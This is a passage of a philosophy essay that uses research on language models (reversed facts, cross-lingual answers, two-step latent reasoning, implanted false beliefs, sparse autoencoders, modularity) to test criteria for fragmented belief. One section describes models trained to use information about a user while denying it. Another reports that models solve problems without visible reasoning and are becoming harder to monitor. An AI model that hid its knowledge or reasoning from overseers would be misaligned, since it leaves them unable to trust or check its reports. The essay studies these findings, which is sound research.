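Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, some extra training (called fine-tuning) on facts about invented celebrities. In one set of 30 facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another set the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always in the same order. They then asked about the facts in both directions:

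| Order in training | Correct when asked in that order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When the name came first in training and the question contained only the description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Neither using other model sizes nor including a third set of facts in both orders helped.

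Jack is in much the same position, since he can give Beatrice Ogden's apartment number but can't name the person in 23-H. Berglund and colleagues also found a gap when they asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

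This difference in access is very sharp, but it doesn't give us useful fragments. If the conditions are "the prompt gives the name" and "the prompt gives the description", the invented facts fall into two groups, and the facts within each group have only their word order in common. If each celebrity's name is a separate condition, each fact is in a group of its own.

A model like GPT-4 can reverse a sentence, since it easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that some reversals are invalid. Someone who learns that Hawthorne is tall hasn't learned who "the tall one" is. But each of the invented descriptions was meant to fit only one person, so invalid reversals don't explain the failure here.

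How the model learned the fact seems to matter most. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, with names left intact. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" would also appear as "Abyssal Melodies of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne". Their models did far better on reversed questions. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) suggests that models trained to answer both ways may store the forward and reverse facts separately. If so, correcting one might not correct the other.

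### The same question in another language

A boundary between languages would be more interesting, because it could separate thousands of facts at once. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) assembled 60,000 facts in 12 languages for *PolyFact*, to study models that learn mostly from English text and often fail to express their knowledge in other languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) collected 20 answers to each question from four models and found that their factual answers were "systematically unstable" across languages.

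Some instability would appear even if there were no boundary between fragments. Suppose a model gives a certain answer half the time in both English and German. If it is asked 20 times in each language, the number of times it gives that answer will still differ by four or more in about 27 percent of such comparisons. Experimenters therefore also need to compare one set of English answers with another.

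Researchers also have to choose what to count. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the claims a model judges correctly in English and measures the share it also judges correctly in another language. Suppose a model judges 100 claims true or false in both English and Spanish. It gets ten right in English, five of those right in Spanish, and the other 90 wrong in both. It scores 50 percent on this measure, although its verdicts in the two languages agree on 95 claims.

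*Fair Fact-Checking* uses the one-way score because an agreement score would reward a model for being wrong in both languages. The one-way score makes sense for checking facts, but agreement is the better guide to whether the same information is available in both languages, since that information can be false. Agreement is still an imperfect guide, because a model that answered "true" to everything would always give the same answer in both languages.

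The kind of question also matters. *SWORD* (2026) tested five models on true statements and distorted versions of them. In two of the models, accuracy in Korean and Japanese dropped more sharply on shuffled statements than on the originals, so a test with only true statements would have missed part of the difference. Von Rad and colleagues found that the gains from the training method that most improved consistency did not carry over to free-form answers. A boundary between languages can therefore disappear for one task and remain for another, so each row of the access table needs to specify both a language and a task.

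A model may also give different answers in different languages because it fails to connect two names for the same thing. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models hardly ever recalled a fact consistently when they represented the people or places in it differently across languages. Such a model is like the person with two mental files on Havel, and both of its files may belong to the same fragment.

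A model may have learned a fact even if it never gives it as an answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions for which a model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate, yet never produced it in 1,000 attempts. If the model had even a 0.3 percent chance of producing the answer on each attempt, it would probably have done so at least once. Egan's Lucille, who could recognise Gretl's name but not produce it, has a mild form of this problem.

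### Two facts and no written steps

Researchers test joint use by asking questions that require two facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models on invented facts such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training also included the combined question with its answer, so that the models could learn how such questions work. For the other 243, the training included only the two separate facts.

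The models had learned the separate facts, and they did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. But the result depended heavily on how the models got the facts:

| Source of the two facts | Combined answers without written steps |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | No better than chance |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | Better than chance |
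| Both in the prompt | Better than chance |
| One from fine-tuning, one from the original training | About 20% correct |

In the last case, the model knew over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. It could have answered about 64 percent of the questions if it had always combined what it knew, but it combined the facts roughly a third of the time. The second case is weaker evidence of joint use, because a model that always sees Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to link Russ directly to Showing.

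The order of the layers that store the two facts might explain some of the failures, but it can't explain a complete failure. A prompt passes through a stack of layers, and if Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the city. If facts were stored in random layers, though, about half the pairs would be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues also trained the two kinds of fact into the right layers, and the model still failed.

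The facts about Russ and Hay share a fragment under the joint-use criterion if and only if an episode of reasoning can include written steps. This dependence on what counts as an episode is already a problem when the criterion is applied to people who can use only three beliefs at a time, and it is worse for models because the experimenter can allow any number of steps.

These results are also getting old. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked newer models questions about real facts, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer at once, and guessing the most common answer would have scored under 5 percent. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of the two-fact questions right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4 did much better, especially when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question:

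| | Two facts | Two facts, with counting | Three facts | Three facts, with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's written reasoning directly. He counted any answer that came with written reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some of the reasoning went unseen.

The numbers from 1 to 300 contain nothing about Tesla, but they let the model do more computation before it answers. If every pair of facts that a model can combine shares a fragment, then counting to 300 moves at least 14% of Gemini's pairs into a shared fragment. It is more plausible that those facts already shared a fragment, and that without the numbers the model could not do enough computation to combine them.

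Another of Greenblatt's comparisons supports the same conclusion. Opus 4.5 got 85.7 percent of questions right when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such numbers, it got 7.3 percent right. It can use two such facts together, so it fails because of the extra step from the sum to the element.

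Model size and the amount of training text also matter. In a birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models that answered one-step questions almost perfectly mostly failed on two-step ones. Only models with eight billion weights and a trillion pieces of training text reached about 50 percent on the two-step questions, and 500 pieces of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

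The largest current models are well beyond this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the properties that let people follow what AI systems are doing are weakening, and that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems of about six minutes. Much of the information needed to solve a maths problem is in the prompt, so this doesn't test whether a model can combine two separately learned facts. Still, it would be rash to assume that GPT-6 Astra shares the limits of the models Balesni and colleagues tested.

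### Teaching a model that gravity follows a different law

One way to apply the storage criterion is to change one piece of information and see how far the change spreads. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The paper compared three methods: stating the claim in the prompt, making a narrow edit to the weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 documents in which the claim was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

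Slocum and colleagues then gave the model tasks where the false claim mattered but the task didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model usually acted on the claim, whether it came from a prompt or from documents. The narrow edits often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest. When the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, the claims from prompts lost much of their influence, while those from documents mostly kept theirs.

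The documents included academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and their variety was a main reason for the spread, so the result is hard to interpret as evidence about storage. If someone corrected Lewis on the train, on Nassau Street and in his office, his answers would change everywhere, even if he had three copies of the belief. The narrow edits are a better test. We would expect their patchy effects if the model had several copies of the belief and the edit reached only some of them, but we would also expect them if the edit was bad.

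The most promising case for a fragment is a model that learned from documents that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used this law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. The wording of that request, which gives away that there is an error, can't fully explain the change, because most of the less absurd claims were still treated as true under the same kind of request.

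This looks like the case of Ron, who plays good chess and gives bad advice. To show that the model has two fragments rather than one unstable belief, we would need to know whether other information switches along with the law. Slocum and colleagues implanted detailed stories, not single sentences, so someone could check whether the model uses several invented details while solving problems and drops all of them when criticising a text.

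Beliefs about gravity were harder to change than beliefs about cakes. The web of belief predicts this because so much depends on the law of gravity, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory also predicts it if the model has many copies of that law. A better test would use a claim that is very common in the training text but supports almost nothing else, such as the first line of a nursery rhyme. If that claim is as hard to change as the law of gravity, copies are the more likely explanation.

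Conflicting claims can also appear in one piece of reasoning. When Slocum and colleagues implanted the cake claim in a model that produces long written reasoning, it wrote that 350°F was the common advice and then settled on 450°F. On the joint-use criterion, both claims were in the same fragment at that moment.

### A new passport and the old head of state

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) combines a changed fact with a question that depends on two facts. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model answers "Japan" when asked for her country. But if it has to name her country's head of state without writing out intermediate steps, it may name the head of state of her old country.

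Shi tested three models on 213 questions like this. After fine-tuning, the models could recall at least 97 percent of the new facts, and they already knew 86 to 91 percent of the second facts. They had answered just over half of the combined questions correctly with their original knowledge, but they answered about 30 percent correctly when the first fact was new.

On the access criterion, the woman's old country seems to be in one fragment and her new country in another. Lewis would give similarly conflicting answers if he corrected only one copy of a belief. But Shi found a simpler fault. Fine-tuning had taught the model to produce the word "Japan" without changing the internal state it uses to look up a head of state. Between 25 and 56 percent of the wrong answers just repeated the new first fact, as when the model gives "Japan" as the name of the head of state.

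Shi then replaced that one state with the state the model is in when it reads about the new country. One model's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from between 21 and 28 percent to about 54 percent, compared with 51 percent with its original facts. So the model had both facts and could take the step between them, but the new fact was in a form that the second step couldn't use.

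This fits what Balesni and colleagues suspected about Russ and Hay, which is that training on the first fact teaches the model to give "Hay" as an answer, while the combined question requires it to start another search from Hay. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews similar findings from earlier work, in which models correctly retrieved the linking person or place but often did not use it further.

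### Telling the explanations apart

A gap in a model's answers can therefore have at least three explanations, and each suggests a different remedy:

| Explanation | What should close the gap | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| A missing step | More room to calculate, or an easier task with the same facts | Naming an element from a sum |
| A fact in an unusable form | Learning the fact differently | Reversed questions, new citizenships |
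| Separate fragments | A cue for the other body of information, which should make many facts available together | Possibly the two laws of gravity |

The remedies can overlap. With enough room to write, a model could answer a reversed question by listing every composer it has heard of and checking what each one wrote, just as Jack could go through his neighbours' names until one reminded him of apartment 23-H. This slow search would work around the problem and tell us little about how the model stores the fact.

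A model's languages would be a good place to look for real fragments. An experimenter could teach a model some invented facts only in Korean and others only in English, then ask questions that require combining two facts, without letting the model write out intermediate steps. Suppose that, whichever language the questions were in, the model combined half of the pairs learned in the same language but only a tenth of the mixed pairs. It would then have two bodies of information, not just many separate gaps. The experimenter would first have to check that the model recognises the same people and places in both languages. Starting with real facts from the original training would also help, since models struggle to combine facts from separate fine-tuning documents.

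### What a model knows and denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use information that they deny having. One model replies as if the user is a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. It's natural to say that the model does know, but what that means depends on which of the four criteria we use.

On the access criterion, the information is available for writing ordinary replies, and we have to find out whether it's also available for direct answers. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* counts information as available for a behaviour only if the behaviour depends on it. An experimenter could train a second model in the same way, but with a male user. If the two models gave the same denials, the denials wouldn't depend on the user's gender, so the information wouldn't count as available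 for direct answers. But a good liar also gives the same denial whatever the secret is, and it would be strange to conclude that the secret isn't available to the liar for direct answers. To distinguish a liar from someone who can't reach the information, an access table needs an independent account of what the speaker wants.

Joint use requires more than replies that happen to suit a woman. We could test for it by asking the model to write "I have arrived" in French in the user's voice. A woman writes "je suis arrivée" and a man writes "je suis arrivé", so the model has to combine the user's gender with a rule of grammar. If it writes "arrivée" for her and "arrivé" for a male user, it can use the information as a premise, and the denial doesn't show that the information is isolated from the rest of what it knows.

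The rate of co-activation depends on which conversations we count. The user's gender might guide nearly every reply about clothes and none about computer code, so the secret would share a fragment with the model's information about clothes among users who ask about clothes, but with almost nothing among users who ask only about code. A person's rates of co-activation depend on how that person lives, but one model can have millions of users at once, and nothing about the model gives us a reason to count one group's conversations rather than another's.

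To apply the storage criterion, one could train the model to answer the direct question by saying that the user is a man, and then look at its other replies. If it still wrote as though the user were a woman, it might have a second copy of the information. But it would also write this way if the training had only taught it to produce the word "man" when asked, as fine-tuning taught Shi's models to produce "Japan".

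## Looking for fragments inside a neural network

Researchers looking for a second copy of a secret in a model can examine its network as well as its answers. They can read every number in the network, change any of them and run the same prompt again, which nobody could do with Lewis's brain.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called artificial neurons. For each prompt, it computes a number for each neuron, called an activation. It often encodes information as a pattern across many neurons, called a direction. It can represent more features of its input than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping patterns, which researchers call superposition. In a causal intervention, a researcher changes some activations or weights and checks whether the output changes.

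Three of the ways to group beliefs have a natural reading inside a network:

- On the storage criterion, two facts share a fragment if the network uses mostly the same weights or components for both.
- On the format criterion, they share a fragment if the network encodes them in the same way. In practice, researchers usually ask whether one fact has the same code in different contexts, such as two languages.
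- On the co-activation criterion, they share a fragment if the features that encode them are active on the same inputs.

Access and joint use concern what the model can do, so testing them still requires questions and answers.

Superposition is a problem for the storage criterion. Two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. At least one neuron then takes part in all three, even though the features may have nothing else in common.

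### One skull, two networks

The clearest evidence that examining a network's internals can settle a question comes from two networks that draw the same skull. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of 15, and the site varied those favourites to make the next set. A small network drew each picture by taking the position of each point and returning its colour. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a Picbreeder network that drew a skull and trained a second network in the usual way to draw the same skull.

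Positions are the only inputs, so the finished picture shows each network's output for every input. The two pictures look identical, so the two networks have the same access table, but they work very differently inside. The bred network makes the left and right sides symmetric in an early layer and keeps them that way. The trained network goes through 12 layers without this symmetry and produces it only in the last step. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights, the bred network's skull opened its mouth or winked, while the trained network's skull was distorted in meaningless ways.

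This is a real version of the case of the two engineers who build different machines to match the same record of behaviour. Changing a weight reveals a difference that can't be seen in the pictures.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each for a different context. A model might have one way of adding for calculus and another for physics, so learning a better method in calculus wouldn't help it in physics. This is much like having redundant copies of a belief. A representation is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other, as when adjusting hair colour in a generated image also changes the leaves in the background. Entanglement is a problem for the storage criterion because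 unrelated things can depend on the same components.

The evidence that language models are like this is weaker. When asked how many things someone has, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers on each of three attempts, but got ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. Kumar and colleagues call this clear evidence of fracture. That seems too strong, because a single adding mechanism would make the same mistake if it received the wrong numbers whenever the things were animals. GPT-4 gets both sums right, and Kumar and colleagues accept that its answers don't show whether the mechanisms have merged or each one has improved.

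### Choosing the parts

Counting the components that two facts share requires knowing what a component is. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations **x** as a sum of a few items from a learned dictionary:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

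Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of item *i*, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that item is active, and **b** is a constant. Most of the *f*ᵢ(**x**) are zero. The researcher chooses how many items the dictionary has.

If a model had one true set of features, a large enough dictionary should find them, and making it larger should add nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, ranging from 768 to 98,304 items. Larger dictionaries contained items that smaller ones lacked. For example, 657 of the items in the 1,536-item dictionary had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

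Other items in large dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues broke down the items of a large dictionary and found that the one for Albert Einstein combined scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Their breakdown accounted for only about 55 percent of the variation among the large dictionary's directions.

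In their simplest example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six items needs two of them, "blue" and "square", to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine can have a single item for each combination. Combinations appear because training rewards a dictionary for using few items at a time, which favours the dictionary of nine.

This choice changes which items are active together, even though the network and the pictures stay the same. Suppose the network sees all nine combinations equally often. With six items, "blue" and "square" are each active on three pictures and together on one, so their co-activation rate is a third. With nine items, no two are ever active together.

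Stricter conditions on the parts might favour one dictionary. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines atoms as directions that are nearly at right angles to each other and can be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild every representation. If the colours and shapes are all at right angles and equally long, "blue square" and "blue circle" are only 60 degrees apart, so this definition selects the six simple items. But angles depend on how one measures them, and the paper introduces its own measure because the usual one distorts results for language models. An atom such as "blue" is also hardly a fragment, and even a perfect list of atoms would leave open how to group them.

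Leask and colleagues aren't sure whether a single correct set of units exists. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, as one might choose between access tables.

### Sorting the parts into groups

An older line of research looked for groups in the weights alone. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated image-recognition networks as maps of connected neurons and divided each into 12 groups. They scored a division by its normalised cut:

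Σ W(*X*ᵢ, rest)/vol(*X*ᵢ)

W(*X*ᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections leading out of group *i*, and vol(*X*ᵢ) is the total strength of the connections attached to its members. A low score means the groups are well separated. Twelve equal groups chosen at random would score about 11, because about eleven-twelfths of each group's connections would lead outside it. Before training, the simplest networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so their groups were barely separated.

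Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Several large networks that other researchers had trained to recognise photographs reliably divided into groups more cleanly than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues also trained small networks on pairs of images placed side by side. Some of these networks had to add the two images' class numbers, so they could process each image separately before combining the results. They stood out more from their shuffled copies than networks trained on pairs from the same class did, but their groups were no better separated in absolute terms.

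A network can be more modular than a shuffled copy of itself without being very modular. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) had already noted that trained networks were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The method also can't find the number of groups, because the researcher sets it. Filan and colleagues got similar results with four, seven and ten groups, but not with two.

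A method that chooses the number of groups itself gives somewhat steadier results. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) covers GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one place in a text to another. It links heads that communicate and groups them by modularity. The procedure is partly random, and nine of ten runs produced five groups while the other produced six. On a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance, the other runs scored 0.84 on average against the first, and 0.67 at worst. But all five induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, were in the same group in every run.

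None of these groups contains facts. Induction heads continue a pattern whatever it is about, so a group of them is a mechanism that many beliefs could use.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the co-activation criterion. The researchers ran ten million prompts through a version of Llama, Meta's openly available model. For each prompt, they found the five neurons in each layer with the most influence on the predicted next piece of text. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They divided the linked neurons into groups at six levels of detail, but no single level was right for every mechanism.

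Most of the groups handle language rather than information about the world. A language model classified those groups from one level which had each passed causal tests on at least ten prompts. It put 42.3 percent under common phrases, such as "each other", and 3.7 percent under retrieval and computation.

### One fact, several questions

A better way to look for beliefs is to start with a fact and find the components that the model uses for it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) does this for simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. It uses different kinds of task, including completing a sentence, picking from four answers and judging whether a statement is true.

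They first followed a model through its training with 230 facts and six tasks. If the model drew every answer from one store, a fact it could use for one task should have been available for any other task it had mastered. In 47.9 percent of the 1,031 cases they could test, the fact wasn't available by the expected point. Differences in difficulty surely explain part of this, since a faint memory of Paris may be enough to pick it from a list. Transfer was indeed worst when the first task only required recognising the answer, but it often failed in the other direction too.

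In four other models, Elhelo and colleagues then searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads for each combination of a fact and a task. The set had to meet three conditions:

1. Switching it off spoils the answer.
2. If the prompt hides the name of the country, restoring the set's usual activity brings the answer back.
3. Neither change has much effect on the same fact in other tasks, or on other facts in the same task.

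They found such sets in every model. In a typical example, about countries' official languages, switching off a set cut accuracy by 29 to 89 percent on its own fact and task, depending on the task, and by at most 8 percent on anything else. The sets for different tasks barely overlapped, even when the search allowed them to.

This is good evidence against a simple picture in which the model has a single store of facts and one general-purpose reader for each task. In that case, removing a fact from the store should impair every task that uses it, and removing a reader should impair its task for every fact. But the search was designed to find specific effects, and it could have found them by removing a little of the store and a little of a reader. Together, those removals might be enough to spoil one answer while leaving the others correct.

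Even if the sets are what they seem, they aren't large fragments. Elhelo and colleagues compare the model to one with a separate knowledge base for each task. But switching off the set for one country's language in multiple-choice questions barely affects the model's answers to the same kind of question about other countries. So on the storage criterion, each combination of fact and task is close to being its own single-fact fragment.

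The separation matters less when a model writes out intermediate steps. In one model, switching off a task's set cut accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 percent when it reasoned in writing first. Switching off sets for other tasks reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned in writing, which suggests that written reasoning draws on several sets.

Languages show a different pattern. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tried to make models forget facts about invented authors. For each language, they identified the directions in the weights that carried the facts, then split these into a part shared by all the languages and a part specific to each. Removing the shared part made the models forget the facts in every language, while removing the part specific to one language made them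 forget the facts mainly in that language.

To answer in Spanish, the model needs both the common part and the Spanish remainder. The Spanish and English versions of a fact are therefore in one fragment if sharing any weights is enough, but in two if they must share all their weights. The alphabet also matters. After Lizzo and Heck removed the English version from Llama 3, the model passed their test for forgetting in Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Roman letters, but not in Hindi in its usual script. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) concludes that success in one language doesn't guarantee comparable forgetting in another.

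The amount of sharing can also vary with training. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained small models from scratch on invented facts in several languages. The models developed either separate or unified representations of the same fact, and they needed a unified one to use a fact in a language other than the one they had learned it in. Riemenschneider and Frank, in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found that larger models begin with separate representations for each language, which gradually converge. If storage determines which beliefs share a fragment, two fragments can merge without any conflict triggering the merger.

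However, a shared code doesn't require shared storage. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models that had each learned a single language independently developed representations that align with each other, even though the models have no weights in common.

### Two museums and a marriage

An invented case shows how far apart the criteria can be. Suppose a network has four facts and uses ten components for each:

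- the museum in Lisbon closes on Mondays (*a*);
- the museum in Porto closes on Tuesdays (*b*);
- Ines is married to Paul (*c*);
- Paul was born in Ghent (*d*).

The museum facts share eight components. But the model can use *a* only in Portuguese and *b* only in English, so it never uses them together. The facts about the couple share one component. The model can use them in either language, and readily combines them to say where Ines's husband was born, which is what people nearly always ask about the couple. The museum facts share no components with the facts about the couple, and the model never combines the two pairs. All four facts are in the same kind of code.

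| Criterion | Groups | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Access, identical profiles | {*a*}, {*b*}, {*c*, *d*} | 3 |
| Access, one fragment per language | {*a*, *c*, *d*}, {*b*, *c*, *d*} | 2 |
| Joint use | {*a*}, {*b*}, {*c*, *d*} | 3 |
| Storage, at least half the components shared | {*a*, *b*}, {*c*}, {*d*} | 3 |
| Format | {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} | 1 |
| Co-activation of facts in answers | {*a*}, {*b*}, {*c*, *d*} | 3 |
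| Co-activation of components | {*a*, *b*}, {*c*, *d*} | 2 |

Joint use and storage both give three fragments but group the facts in opposite ways, so two researchers who compared only the totals would think they agreed. Whether facts count as co-activated depends on what one records. For example, a question about Lisbon activates eight of the ten components for the Porto fact, even though the answer doesn't use that fact. The storage result also depends on the threshold. Requiring only one shared component would put the couple together and leave two fragments.

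An engineer who wants to correct *a* without damaging *b* needs to know that they share components. But knowing this doesn't help predict what the model will infer about Ines, and joint use is a much better guide to that.

### Can interventions pick out one grouping?

A defender of real divisions could reply that it is easy to describe a network in many ways, and that we should count only the groups that make a difference when someone intervenes. The skulls support this reply. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can match in everything we observe and still differ under intervention.

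Shilov and colleagues tested their groups of neurons in this way. They measured how much an intervention changed the model's predictions by the divergence

D = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)]

where *p*(*w*) and *q*(*w*) are the probabilities of the next piece of text *w* before and after the intervention. D is zero if nothing changes. To pass, a group had to be necessary, so that removing it gave a D of at least 0.7. It also had to be sufficient, so that D was at most 0.2 when they kept the group and removed the other neurons in the same layers, apart from a few that are almost always active. Finally, removing the group and those others together had to matter as well.

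One group of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing the six gave a median D of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four almost-always-active neurons, of the 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. It's hard to dismiss a group like this as a product of how the researchers described the network.

But such groups are uncommon. At least one group passed for one or more layers on only 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. The search may have missed some groups, and it covered only the last position in each prompt. Still, for most prompts, these tests haven't yet provided evidence for any grouping.

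Where a group does pass, it may not be the only one. Shilov and colleagues removed the other neurons in the six layers and tried different subsets of the "an" group on 100 prompts:

| Neurons kept from the group | Average D |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest and its best partner | 0.07 |
| That partner and one other, without the strongest | About 0.2 |
| The strongest alone | 0.68 |
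| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron and its best partner are enough by themselves but not quite necessary, because D is only 0.65 when we remove them. Removing a particular third neuron as well raises D to 2.20, so those three together would probably pass both tests. The full group of six also passes both. We could prefer the smallest group that passes, though there may be ties.

Backups cause a deeper problem. Suppose a model has two complete copies of a fact, and either is enough to produce the answer. Removing one copy changes nothing, so neither is necessary alone, and only the two together pass both tests. The tests would group the copies together, while Bendaña and Mandelbaum would put them in two fragments. Backups may be common. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, studied models made of thousands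 of small networks called experts, only a few of which run at a time. They found experts that were more active when a model answered a question correctly in some languages than when it got it wrong in others. When they switched off about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts, the model no longer answered correctly in just over 40 percent of cases. The other answers may have survived because the facts had backups, or because the method picked the wrong experts.

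The result also depends on which effect researchers test for. The Spanish remainder belongs to the group if the effect is answering in Spanish, but not if it is answering in every language. Interventions don't remove the grain problem, because researchers still have to choose the effect and how large it must be. But once they have made those choices, a proposed grouping can fail the test.

Interventions could also show whether the model that learned a false law of gravity from invented documents has a separate fragment for it. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) already provides suitable tools, which locate and intervene on conflicting facts that a model has learned from its training data. Researchers could look for an intervention that makes the model solve physics problems with the true law, then check what else changes. If a dozen other details from the same documents disappeared with the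 false law, while false claims from unrelated documents remained, that would be good evidence that those details and the law belong to one fragment. But if every false claim disappeared, the intervention would probably have just made the model more sceptical.

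## Whether fragments need determinate boundaries

Researchers who intervene on a network still have choices to make, and so does anyone who sorts a person's beliefs into fragments. A sceptic can turn this into an argument against using fragments to explain anything:

1. Fragments explain a person's behaviour only if the boundaries between them aren't arbitrary.
2. The criteria for drawing boundaries disagree about cases.
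3. Nothing independent of the criteria selects one of them as correct.
4. So the boundaries are arbitrary.
5. So fragments don't explain a person's behaviour.

Norby objected that calling a fragment active only redescribes what the person does. A sceptic about determinate boundaries can accept that a fragment would explain something once a theorist had drawn its boundaries, but sees no reason to draw them in one place rather than another.

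The requirement that boundaries not be arbitrary is a little too strong. Suppose a hospital reports that patients over 65 fall more often than younger ones. If the risk rises steadily with age, 65 is an arbitrary cutoff, and 63 or 68 would do just as well. The report still helps explain why a patient of 90 fell. But her age explains the fall on its own, so we could drop the two groups without losing anything. A safer premise is that a boundary adds to an explanation only if it matters roughly where the boundary is. This premise is still a problem for fragments, because they might be as dispensable as the category "over 65".

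The criteria conflict in the invented network with two museums and in the two split-brain patients. A sceptic who wants to give up fragments altogether needs such conflicts to be common in ordinary people, but nobody knows how common they are.

Disagreement between the criteria also doesn't show that the boundaries are arbitrary if we use the criteria to predict different things. We can use access to predict what a fire expert will say about a back-burn, and storage to predict whether correcting him about back-burns will change what he says about other fires. Both predictions can be right even if the two criteria group his beliefs differently. So the boundaries could be non-arbitrary even if no single criterion is correct. A sceptic who infers arbitrariness from disagreement has to assume that a division is arbitrary unless it is the only correct one.

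### A bog between two valleys

That assumption confuses arbitrariness with vagueness and relativity to a purpose, which are both milder. A boundary is vague if some cases near it are unclear. A division is relative to a purpose if a different purpose would favour a different division. A division is arbitrary if nothing, not even a purpose, favours it over quite different divisions.

Suppose a wide, flat bog lies between two valleys. Flood engineers divide the land by which river the rain drains into. A bus company groups the upper western valley with the eastern one, because a tunnel makes the eastern town quicker to reach. In the bog, water seeps both ways, so no exact line marks where one river's basin ends.

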